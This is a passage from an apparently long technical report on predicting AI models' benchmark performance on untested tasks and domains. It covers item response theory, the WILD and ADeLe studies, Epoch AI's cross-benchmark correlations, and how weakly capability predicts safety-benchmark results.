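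If every earlier model scored close to zero on a benchmark, the forecast for a new model stays near zero even if that model can solve the tasks. The same problem arises in ProEval with questions that every past model failed. Running the new model on a small random sample of the benchmark's questions would reveal the error.

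## Predicting a new task from estimated abilities

BenchPress treats a benchmark as a single score, so it ignores how hard the individual questions are. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, works with individual questions. It describes each model by a latent ability, an unobserved quantity that drives the model's results on many questions. It describes each question by its difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. An evaluator who knows a model's ability and the questions' properties can predict the model's score on questions it hasn't attempted.

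### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In the standard version, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \delta)}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability, and $\alpha$ is its discrimination. The log-odds of success are $\alpha(\theta - \delta)$. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and a higher discrimination makes the chance rise more steeply around that point.

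| Question | Difficulty $\delta$ | Discrimination $\alpha$ | Model with ability 0 | Model with ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 1 | 50% | 73% |
| X | 0 | 3 | 50% | 95% |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 12% | 27% |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 0.2% | 5% |

If a new task consisted of these four questions, the forecast score would be the average of the four chances, which is 28% for the weaker model and 50% for the stronger one. For multiple-choice questions, statisticians usually add a floor for guessing. With four options, the stronger model's chance on question Y becomes $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.27$, or about 45%.

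To estimate a new model's ability, the evaluator starts from a prior, such as the spread of abilities among earlier models, and updates it on each right or wrong answer. An answer adds $\alpha^2 p(1-p)$ to the precision of the estimate (one over its variance), where $p$ is the model's chance of success. This quantity, called Fisher information, is largest when $p$ is 50%, because the evaluator learns little from a question the model is nearly sure to pass or fail. With a prior standard deviation of 1, sixteen questions at $p = 50\%$ reduce the standard deviation to about 0.45 if $\alpha = 1$ and about 0.24 if $\alpha = 2$.

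This forecasting method relies on the strong assumption that results on two tasks are correlated only because both depend on the same ability, so once that ability is known, a result on one task adds nothing to the forecast for the other. As a result, neither the statistical model nor its stated margin of error accounts for the possibility that a strong AI model will do unexpectedly badly on one particular task.

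With several abilities, each question also has a loading for each ability, which states how much the question depends on it. The log-odds become

$$\alpha\,(K_1\theta_1 + K_2\theta_2 + \dots - \delta).$$

Suppose a model has a reasoning ability of 2 and a knowledge ability of −0.5, and a question has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1. The model has a 73% chance of answering correctly if the question depends only on reasoning, and an 18% chance if it depends only on knowledge. If the question has a loading of 1 on both, the chance is 62%, because the abilities add up and strong reasoning compensates for weak knowledge.

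### Forecasts for 112 held-out tasks

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts on a large scale in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They built a dataset called WILD, in which 65 models each answered the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks.

They divided the models at random into 55 for training and 10 for testing, and repeated this 20 times. In the main experiment, the evaluator could give each test model questions from 16 tasks and then had to predict its scores on 112 others. The target for each of the 112 tasks was the model's score on 128 questions.

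Their main statistical model has three abilities, including a general ability that affects every question. They fitted it to the training models' answers, then kept the questions' parameters fixed and estimated only each test model's abilities. They compared it with a single-ability version and with a separate regression for each target task.

The best results came from using several abilities and choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers. The selection rule picks the question that most reduces uncertainty in the predictions for the target tasks, much as ProEval picks prompts. The predicted task scores were off by less than 7 percentage points on average after 16 questions, and by less than 6 after 128. When the evaluator had to choose all the questions in advance, a single ability did about as well up to 32 questions, and regression was the most accurate at 1,024.

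Assuming several abilities instead of one improved predictions most for specialised models. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, was the hardest to predict, and with 16 questions its prediction error was much larger when the evaluator assumed a single ability. With 128 questions, assuming several abilities gave a lower error on every task.

Some of the remaining error is noise in the scores. A score on 128 questions has a standard error of up to 4.4 points, which could account for about 1 of the 7 points. If uncertainty about the model's abilities were the main problem, using eight times as many questions should have cut the error by much more than about a point. Most of the rest is probably specific to particular combinations of model and task, which three abilities can't describe.

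Krumdick and colleagues also accounted for length, since some questions require far more text than others. Choosing questions by their expected information divided by their expected length reduced the text needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) to 22,000. Choosing the questions with the shortest expected length, regardless of information, worked badly.

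### What the evaluator knew about the "unseen" tasks

The 112 tasks were unseen only in that the test model's answers to them were hidden. All 55 training models had answered every question in them, including the 128 that made up the target score, so the evaluator had estimates of each question's difficulty, discrimination and loadings before the test model answered anything.

The selection rule also used this information, since it relied on the target questions' loadings to choose questions that would be informative about them. Krumdick and colleagues call the regression baseline "somewhat privileged" because it trains directly on each target task, while item response theory estimates abilities without information about which tasks will be targets. That description is fair when the questions are drawn at random, but their best method also used information about the targets to choose its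 questions.

Questions that every training model got right, or every one got wrong, have no finite difficulty estimate. For these, the method predicts that the new model will do what all the others did. Like ProEval, it therefore cannot predict when a model will solve a question that no earlier model could.

The random divisions also made prediction easier. Of the 163 tasks, 57 are subjects of the MMLU exam, so a held-out subject almost always had other subjects from the same exam among the tested tasks. Of the 65 models, 17 belong to the Qwen family, so a Qwen model in the test group would nearly always have had other Qwen models in the training group. A harder test would keep each benchmark and each model family entirely on one side of the division, as *CogBattery* does for families.

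The main analysis leaves out models that write long reasoning before they answer. A small additional study of one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted its performance on eight tasks from its results on eight others and found no significant loss of accuracy. Krumdick and colleagues caution that their tasks are mostly short and have clear answers, so the abilities they estimate may be of little use for predicting performance on long projects or tasks that require software tools.

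### Principal components, latent factors and model size

A forecast can be accurate even if the estimated "abilities" don't correspond to anything an evaluator would call an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, examines this problem. A score has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. For example, scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz. If all the scores correlate equally, there is little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

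Kearns analyzed how 4,395 models from a public leaderboard scored on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and reasoning puzzles. Correlations between subtasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Bigger models tend to do better on most subtasks, so Kearns suspected that a dominant factor in such data may reflect model size. The average correlation was still 0.48 after adjusting for size.

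The thesis compares three ways of predicting a left-out subtask:

- Model size alone, measured by the number of parameters.
- Principal components, which summarise the other 18 scores in a few numbers that capture as much of their variance as possible. This is the basis of observational scaling laws, the method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend for predicting stronger models.
- Latent factors that depend partly on size. Unlike principal components, they allow each subtask its own measurement error, so a quirk of one subtask need not distort the estimated abilities.

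Kearns estimated the abilities from the other 18 subtasks, then modeled how scores on the left-out subtask depend on those abilities, using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it. Kearns then tested the fit on the top 20%. The errors below are mean squared errors on a transformed scale similar to log-odds, so they don't translate directly into percentage points.

| Predictor | Error on the lower 80% | Error on the top 20% |
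|---|---|---|
| Latent factors with model size | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Latent factors with size had the lowest average error, 22% below that of principal components and 68% below that of size alone. Both methods that use other scores beat size alone on all 19 subtasks, so their advantage over it is solid. The difference between the two is much less certain. Latent factors had the lower error on only 12 of the 19 subtasks, and Kearns reports that the advantage was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$). A paired test would suit the design better, because both methods predict the same subtasks, but on the published errors it still gives a p-value of about 0.18. One subtask, about the time of day when a person could have been free for an activity, produces about 70% of the total difference. Without it, the average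 error is 0.89 for latent factors and 0.99 for principal components.

The thesis doesn't report a prediction test for latent factors without size, so it can't show whether adding size improved the forecasts. Kearns also argues that including size removes an illusory general factor, but that factor seems to have shrunk because the scores were converted to the log-odds-like scale. The largest factor explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks share in the simplest version and 41% in the final version, which includes both size and the conversion. It also explained 41% in a version with the conversion but without size.

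The left-out subtasks were new only to the top fifth of models. Roughly 3,500 other models had results on each one, and those results determined its difficulty and its links to the abilities. Krumdick and colleagues point out that many models on this leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models, so the data contain less independent evidence than 3,500 unrelated models would provide. On the other hand, predicting the top scorers from the rest is difficult. Kearns selected them by the score to be predicted, so they include models that did surprisingly well on that subtask, and any method will tend to underestimate those models.

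In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) calculate a model's abilities from a term shared by its whole family plus the effects of its size and the amount of its training data. This means they can give a prediction interval for a family member that nobody has evaluated. They still need other models' scores to fit each benchmark's loadings and difficulty, so the method doesn't help with a benchmark that nobody has run.

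### Rating what a task demands

When no model has been tested on a task, the missing information has to come from the task itself. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, get it by rating each question on the abilities it requires, using a system called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

It has 18 scales, each with a rubric that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above and gives examples. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two are atypicality, which is low for questions that a model may have memorised, and volume, which is higher when a question combines many simple steps. An exercise with ten additions has a greater volume than one with a single addition, but demands the same level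 of quantitative reasoning. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

Suppose a question describes someone moving a marble while its owner is away, then asks where the owner will look for it. It may be rated level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A question's 18 ratings are its demand profile. A language model assigns the ratings by following the rubrics, and Zhou and colleagues checked these ratings against human ones. They rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way and ran 15 models on them.

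An evaluator makes a forecast for a new task in four steps:

1. Run the model on the rated questions.
2. Train an "assessor", a small statistical model that predicts from a question's ratings whether this particular model will answer correctly.
3. Have a language model rate the questions in the new task with the same rubrics.
4. Feed those ratings into the assessor, and average the predicted chances for a forecast of the whole task.

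The evaluator makes this calculation without other models' results, by assuming that questions with similar demand profiles are about equally hard for the model. The ratings thus serve the same purpose as text embeddings in ProEval's version for new benchmarks. An embedding can place two questions close together because they share a topic, while the rubrics are meant to measure only what makes a question hard.

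Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a system whose four abilities are at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2. They predict that it will fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is below the required 4. This comparison explains the predicted failure, which a similarity between embeddings would not. A surplus in one ability doesn't compensate for a shortage in another here, whereas it can in the formula for several abilities. The actual assessor is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so it can learn either pattern from the data.

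### Accuracy on seen and unseen tasks

The study later appeared in *Nature* as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026). A blog post by the ADeLe Team reports the accuracy for each model as an AUC, the ranking measure Truong and Koyejo also used. The table shows five of the 15 models. "Seen" means the assessor trained on other questions from the same task, and "unseen" means it trained only on other tasks.

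| Model | New questions, seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.851 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.853 | 0.809 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.781 | 0.732 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.775 | 0.745 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.825 | 0.797 |

The average loss from moving to unseen tasks is less than 0.03, which is encouraging because the assessor had no results on those tasks from any model. But the tasks came from the same collection of benchmarks, so some unseen tasks probably resembled others in the training data. Zhou and colleagues also left out whole benchmarks, and say that the demand ratings gave better forecasts on those than embeddings or a fine-tuned language model did.

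The AUC doesn't measure how far off a forecast for a whole task will be. If every predicted probability were 20 percentage points too high, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUC. The AUC can also be high because the assessor separates easy tasks from hard ones, even if it can't predict which questions within a task the model will fail.

Calibration, the match between forecast chances and actual success rates, is more informative here. Outside the training distribution, the average gap was 2.2 percentage points for the assessor and 7.5 for a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the questions. The two were almost equally good at ranking, so the ratings' main advantage was in predicting the level of success, which is also what an evaluator needs for a task average. But the calculation groups questions by forecast chance, regardless of task, so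 forecasts that are too high for one task and too low for another can look well calibrated overall.

ADeLe needs far more results from the model under test than WILD's method does. Krumdick and colleagues could start forecasting after 16 questions because 55 other models had already answered every question in the set. An ADeLe assessor instead uses a model's own answers to learn how that model responds to demands. Zhou and colleagues offer a smaller version of the battery that mostly removes questions with redundant profiles. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the scales to choose small test sets for other benchmarks.

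The ADeLe Team argues that scales based on a population of models are unstable. If nearly every model in a generation has an ability, or nearly every model lacks it, the ability explains none of the differences between them and the analysis won't find it. A rubric avoids this problem and can assign a level to a question that no model has solved. But the rubric's top category combines everything at level 5 or above, and some scales have few questions near the top (attention has 19 at its highest level). The published system is still version 1.0, from March 2025. The team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since then, and asks other researchers to help develop newer versions.

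### Where a new task's difficulty comes from

Every method in this section requires knowing how difficult the target task is and how it depends on each ability. A benchmark's name is an unreliable guide to the abilities it tests. The ADeLe Team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks said they measured with the demand ratings of the questions. It found that nine of the benchmarks did not adequately measure any of the abilities their designers had claimed. The team's criteria were strict, but the result is a reason not to assume that a "reasoning" benchmark depends mainly on reasoning. In the earlier example with two abilities, mistaking which one the question depends on changes the forecast from 73% to 18%, however precisely the evaluator knows the model's abilities.

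Errors in estimated difficulty matter just as much. As with ProEval's averages, they cancel over many questions only if they are independent. If an unfamiliar answer format makes every question in a task harder than the rubric suggests, averaging over the questions does not reduce that error.

An invented example shows how much it helps to run other models on the task. Suppose the rating implies a 73% success rate (log-odds 1), and the rated difficulty of the task as a whole has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose each model deviates from its expected result on any one task by 0.3, a typical error of about 5 points, similar to that in WILD, and that the abilities and loadings are known. The evaluator then runs some other models on 100 questions each, and their results agree with the rating.

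| Evidence about the new task | 95% range for the target model's success rate |
|---|---|
| Rating only | 26% to 95% |
| Rating and one other model's results | 52% to 87% |
| Rating and five other models' results | 58% to 84% |
| Difficulty known exactly | 60% to 83% |
| Rating and 100 questions answered by the target model | 64% to 81% |

Testing one other model on the new task removes most of the uncertainty that can be removed without testing the target model. Testing five gets close to the limit set by the target model's own deviation. The example makes prediction easier by assuming that the loadings are known. To estimate the difficulty and the loadings on three abilities from task scores alone, the evaluator would need at least four models with different mixtures of abilities, and more to average out their individual deviations.

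## From one domain to another: what Epoch AI's benchmark correlations show

We can estimate a new task's difficulty fairly well from a few other models' results on it. But a customer may care about a whole domain in which the model has not been tested. For example, a developer may have tested a model thoroughly on mathematics and want to know how good it will be at programming. The forecast then depends on how strongly performance in different domains is correlated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published estimates of this correlation that look encouraging at first.

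### Correlations within and between categories

Epoch selected 15 benchmarks (its summary says 17) from its public collection of benchmark scores so that every pair had at least five models in common. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. For each pair, it calculated a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. Epoch preferred ranks because scores level off as models approach 100%, so two benchmarks rarely have a straight-line relationship.

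The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, and 0.73 overall. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicted its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on a second coding benchmark would have. Epoch takes these correlations as support for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. The index's median correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90, but a high figure is unsurprising because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

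Two unrelated benchmarks that share only five models would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over roughly a hundred pairs is much steadier than any single pair's correlation, although the pairs aren't independent because they overlap in both benchmarks and models. Epoch also warns that the available scores come from a selected group of models.

Larger collections show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, in which a single factor explains 75% of the variance. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks themselves, so their results don't depend on which scores developers chose to publish. They labelled 17 of the benchmarks with four capability concepts, such as knowledge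 and reasoning. Models' rankings on benchmarks for different concepts often correlated as strongly as their rankings on benchmarks for the same concept.

Models that do well at mathematics tend to do well at coding, even though the two look like different skills. If that pattern holds across the domains people have checked, it probably holds for an untested domain too, and an evaluator could use an $r$ of about 0.68 to forecast performance there.

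### What a correlation of 0.68 is worth

Even if we accept the figure, the forecast has a wide margin of error. In the earlier two-task example, the evaluator expected the model to score 50% on both tasks, and it then scored 88% on the first. With a correlation of 0.68, the 95% range for its score on the second task is 48% to 94%.

Adding more benchmarks helps less than one might hope, because benchmarks from the same category provide overlapping information. The next table treats Epoch's medians as ordinary correlations between normally distributed, noise-free scores, with a standard deviation of 1 for the target benchmark before any other results are known.

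| Results available for the model | Standard deviation left for the target |
|---|---|
| One benchmark from another category | 0.73 |
| Five benchmarks from one other category | 0.67 |
| An unlimited number from one other category | 0.64 |
| One benchmark from each of three other categories | 0.64 |
| One benchmark from the target's own category | 0.61 |

Three benchmarks from three different categories are as informative as any number of benchmarks from a single category. One benchmark in the target domain is more informative than either, so a developer who can run one more test should usually run it in that domain.

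### Model generations

The correlation itself may be misleading because benchmarks cover models from different date ranges, a limitation Epoch acknowledges. METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. Epoch AI's newsletter adds that wide date ranges help explain some high correlations for METR's measure and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though current models do differ on them.

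An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model's score on each of two tasks is the average for its generation plus the model's own deviation. The deviations have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2 between the tasks. The generation averages have a variance of 3 and rise in step on both tasks. Across all models, the covariance between the tasks is $3 + 0.2 = 3.2$ and the variance on each task is $3 + 1 = 4$, so the correlation is 0.8. In general, if the variance between generations is $v$ times the variance within one,

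$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{v + r_{\text{within}}}{v + 1}.$$

With $v = 3$, two tasks that are uncorrelated within a generation still have a pooled correlation of 0.75, which is higher than Epoch's median correlation between categories.

For a buyer choosing between two current models, the relevant correlation is 0.2. The model that is better on the first task has a 56% chance of also being better on the second, compared with 80% for two models drawn at random from all generations. The pooled figure is appropriate for comparing an old model with a new one, but the test result is hardly needed for that comparison. If the newer generation is ahead by 3 on average, a new model beats an old one on the second task about 98% of the time, regardless of their scores on the first.

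In this example, a model's release date also predicts its score on the second task better than its score on the first task does. The prediction error has a standard deviation of 1.2 when only the first score is known, 1.0 when only the model's generation is known, and 0.98 when both are known, so the first score adds almost nothing once the generation is known.

Solving the formula for $r_{\text{within}}$ gives an idea of what Epoch's medians could mean for models of the same generation.

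| Variance between generations, relative to within | Same category (pooled 0.79) | Different categories (pooled 0.68) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 could hide a large difference between domains. If generations account for two thirds of the variance (the third row), a coding result helps somewhat to forecast another coding result within a generation, but a mathematics result is almost useless. The calculation assumes that both tasks improve in step from one generation to the next. If they don't, the correlations within a generation are higher than in the table. A ratio of 3 (the bottom row) is probably too high for Epoch's data, because it would mean that models better at mathematics are worse at coding than others of their generation.

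### How much of the correlation survives

Newer models are better on the whole, but the strength of the trend varies. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.880 between release date and estimated capability among 757 models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses Kendall's $\tau$ to compare release dates with success rates at the largest computing budget tested. Ignoring ties, one can convert $\tau$ into the share of model pairs in which the newer model did better.

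| Benchmark | Kendall's $\tau$ with release date | Pairs in which the newer model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security exercises | 0.944 | 97% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.867 | 93% |
| FrontierMath | 0.867 | 93% |
| HLE (hard academic questions) | 0.733 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.414 | 71% |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 0.067 | 53% |

An evaluator who had seen only the first four rows would have forecast a clear improvement on HealthBench, but the newer model did better there in barely more than half of the pairs. A trend shared by the tested domains is some evidence about an untested one, though it did not hold for HealthBench.

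In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) divided models into four eras and measured how their scores correlated within each era on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval (coding). The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.72 in the first era, 0.90 in the second, 0.73 in the third and 0.43 in the last, which began in September 2024 with models that reason at length before answering. Models may be becoming more specialised, as Krakauer suggests, but the last era contains only four models. A correlation of 0.43 from four models has a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 0.98, and averaging over six pairs of benchmarks does little to narrow it because all six correlations come from the same four models.

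The earlier eras suggest that release dates don't produce all of the correlation. If they did, it should have nearly vanished within an era, but in the second era, with eight models, it was 0.90. One likely reason is that models released in the same year can differ greatly in size. In the data that Kearns analysed, size accounted for part of the correlation between subtasks, though it explained 52% of the variance on one subtask and only 12% on another.

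The average correlation of about 0.5 that remained after adjusting for size is probably a better starting point than 0.68 for comparing similar models. However, Kearns's subtasks all came from one benchmark, so they were more alike than separate domains are. The right figure could be even lower for two leading models of the same age and similar size.

### One ability or several

If a single ability drove all scores, an evaluator could measure it once and forecast performance in every domain. Epoch AI's 2025 *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in scores that such an ability wouldn't explain. Epoch used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, then searched for the weighted sums of scores that explained the most variance.

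The first sum explained about half of the variance and had positive, fairly equal weights on the benchmarks, so it looks like general capability. The second was only borderline significant. Models with high values on it do well at operating computers and completing office tasks, and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the title. Filling in missing scores from similar models tends to strengthen whatever those models have in common, so the true share of variance explained by general capability may be somewhat lower than half.

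That share varies widely between studies, partly because they include different models and tests. It is 90% for Krakauer's 19 models on five well-known benchmarks, and 39% for the 54 open models and 13 psychological tasks in *CogBattery*. Even a strong general factor can fail to reflect a specialised model's strengths. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own domain.

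It is harder to explain why a general factor exists at all. Epoch describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one separately because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

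In the deep world, strong results in mathematics and coding are good evidence about an untested domain. In the contingent world, they mostly show that the developer worked on mathematics and coding, and nobody may well have worked on a domain that has no benchmark. The correlation of 0.68 comes only from domains that somebody considered important enough to test, so applying it to a neglected domain assumes that the reason for the neglect doesn't affect the correlation.

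Epoch considers the Claude factor slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents without its models also becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though they might buy such data even if it improved other skills too. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that has not leaked into their training data, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention, which would bias a collection of such tests.

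### Four abilities and strong priors

An independent Bayesian version of the capabilities index, from September 2026, replaces the single score with four. They correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks on a computer, and older question-answering tests. Only 6% of its score matrix is filled in, and the average model has about six benchmark scores.

With so little data, repeated fits produced two different sets of abilities. The developers got a single set only after adding two assumptions about how the test-takers rank. The first applies to the human baselines, which they included alongside the models, and requires a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. The second treats each new release in a model family as likely to improve on the previous one in all four abilities.

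In a leave-one-out comparison, four abilities predicted scores far better than one, even without the ordering assumptions. The evidence for more than one dimension therefore doesn't depend on those assumptions, although the identity of the dimensions does. Some of the improvement comes from the human test-takers. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can fit both. So the comparison is weaker evidence about how much models differ from each other.

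The second assumption also creates a correlation between domains. No leading model has results on the older tests that define the fourth ability, so a new model's estimate for that ability comes from the prior that each release will be better at everything. When a model has no results in a domain, such a method mainly returns the evaluator's belief in general progress. That belief is a reasonable starting point, but getting a narrow interval from it is not evidence that the belief is right.

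### Whether domain labels help

If abilities differ by domain, results from related tasks should improve a forecast more than results from unrelated ones. *CogBattery* tests this by forecasting scores for left-out model families. Its tasks fall into five groups, including working memory and social reasoning. The researchers first predicted each score from the largest common component of the other 12 tasks, then added the average score on tasks from the same group.

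The addition reduced the error from 1.563 to 1.515, or 3.0%, with a 95% interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. The researchers also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and 14.6% of these arbitrary groupings did at least as well. Simulations suggest that this comparison can detect groups as distinct as those in human data. When the simulated tasks had such groups, the real grouping ranked in the top 5% in 97 of 100 cases. The interval alone would not have shown the effect in most of those cases.

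The psychological labels therefore probably mark less distinct abilities in these models than in people. This agrees with the BenchPress experiment in which removing all the other benchmarks in the target's category had no detectable effect. But it doesn't show that a general factor is enough. If the errors are in units of the spread between families, as the procedure implies, then predicting the average for every family would have given an error of about 1. Both forecasts had larger errors than that, so the common component transferred poorly to new families, and using results from the same group didn't fix this.

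A benchmark's subject label can be a poor guide to which other benchmarks it correlates with, because benchmarks also share features unrelated to their subject. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same design, such as the same answer format, sometimes correlated more strongly with each other than with benchmarks for the same concept. An evaluator choosing a benchmark to stand in for an untested task should therefore match the task's format as well as its subject. Results on a multiple-choice chemistry exam may predict results on a multiple-choice law exam better than they predict how well a model plans an experiment.

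### Shared trends and different levels

An evaluator can't predict a model's score from a high correlation alone. If every model scored 40 points lower in law than in mathematics, the correlation would be 1, but an evaluator who assumed equal scores would be wrong by 40 points every time. The evaluator also needs the expected performance on the target before any test, which is $\mu_B$ in the formula for two tasks.

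METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Its main estimates come from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. In 2025, METR extended these estimates to other domains. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that horizons in those domains showed similar exponential trends but different absolute values, and that METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

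The shared trend helps forecast how fast a domain will improve once somebody has measured its current level. Without that measurement, the forecast can be wrong by years. Suppose horizons double every six months in two domains, and one is at eight hours while the other is a hundred times shorter, at about five minutes. The second domain needs 6.6 doublings to reach eight hours, which takes more than three years.

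*Where's my ten minute AGI* gives an example from OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People took a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded on roughly 73% of the tasks, while the best systems at the time succeeded on little more than 40%. Yet those systems could also quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. Both are desk work, but a time horizon measured on programming tasks would have predicted AI performance on either poorly.

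The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided this kind of extrapolation in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on AISI's cyber evaluations as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Because the tests covered only cyber, AISI says that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from them.

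That is sound practical advice, though too strict if taken literally, since the result should shift expectations about other technical skills at least a little. A lag of a few months compares models of nearly the same generation, where correlations between domains are likely to be lowest. AISI's own results vary even within cyber security. On short exercises, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out 5 months earlier. On a simulated attack against a corporate network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5 and came out 7 months before DeepSeek V4-Pro.

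### From capability to safety

Safety results are scarcer than capability results, so people may want to infer safety from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how the two are related in *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting general gains in capability as progress on safety. They gave each of 24 base models (trained only to predict text) and 22 chat models a capability score, using the main component of the models' results on 14 ordinary benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and results on safety benchmarks, choosing the sign so that a positive value means more capable models tend to be safer.

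| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.83 |
| ETHICS, average | Understanding moral concepts | 0.80 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | 0.46 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Resisting harmful requests | −0.37 to 0.24 |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.73 |
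| WMDP | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.87 to −0.86 |

Ren and colleagues argued that researchers should concentrate on safety problems with a low capability correlation, because general progress won't solve those by itself. An evaluator making forecasts can use a strong correlation whether it is positive or negative. A capable chat model from that period probably understood moral concepts well and knew a lot about dangerous biology. Its capability was of little use for predicting whether it would refuse a harmful request, so evaluators had to test refusals directly.

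The table also shows how a benchmark's label can mislead. ETHICS measures whether a model understands morality, which is a capability, and a model can understand a rule without following it. Desai and colleagues found a similar problem with the accuracy score on BBQ, a bias benchmark. Model rankings by this score correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The score is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models, so readers of those announcements may be getting a second measure of reasoning instead of a measure of bias.

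The correlation between capability and safety can also change sign when developers change how they train models. On a test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, Ren and colleagues found that safety had a correlation with capability of −0.25 among base models and 0.55 among chat models. A forecast based on the base models would have wrongly predicted that more capable chat models would tend to refuse less.

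Later studies mostly find a weak link between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) compares models' tendency towards dangerous actions with their ratings on LMArena, where users vote on answers, and describes the two as largely decoupled. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that capability and a misalignment measure correlated at −0.45 for its first 21 models, 0.07 for 19 models added later, and −0.16 for all 40. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance, since two samples of this size from one population would differ by that much about 11% of the time, but an evaluator who relied on the first figure would still have forecast the new models badly.

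In that study, a model's developer predicted its safety scores better than its capability did. After adjusting for capability, differences between organisations accounted for roughly a third of the variation in one safety measure and over half in another, while correlations within organisations averaged close to zero. Desai and colleagues found that even rankings on two benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly, so a good score on one refusal benchmark may not predict a good score on another.

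## No failures found: what clean tests say about a dangerous capability

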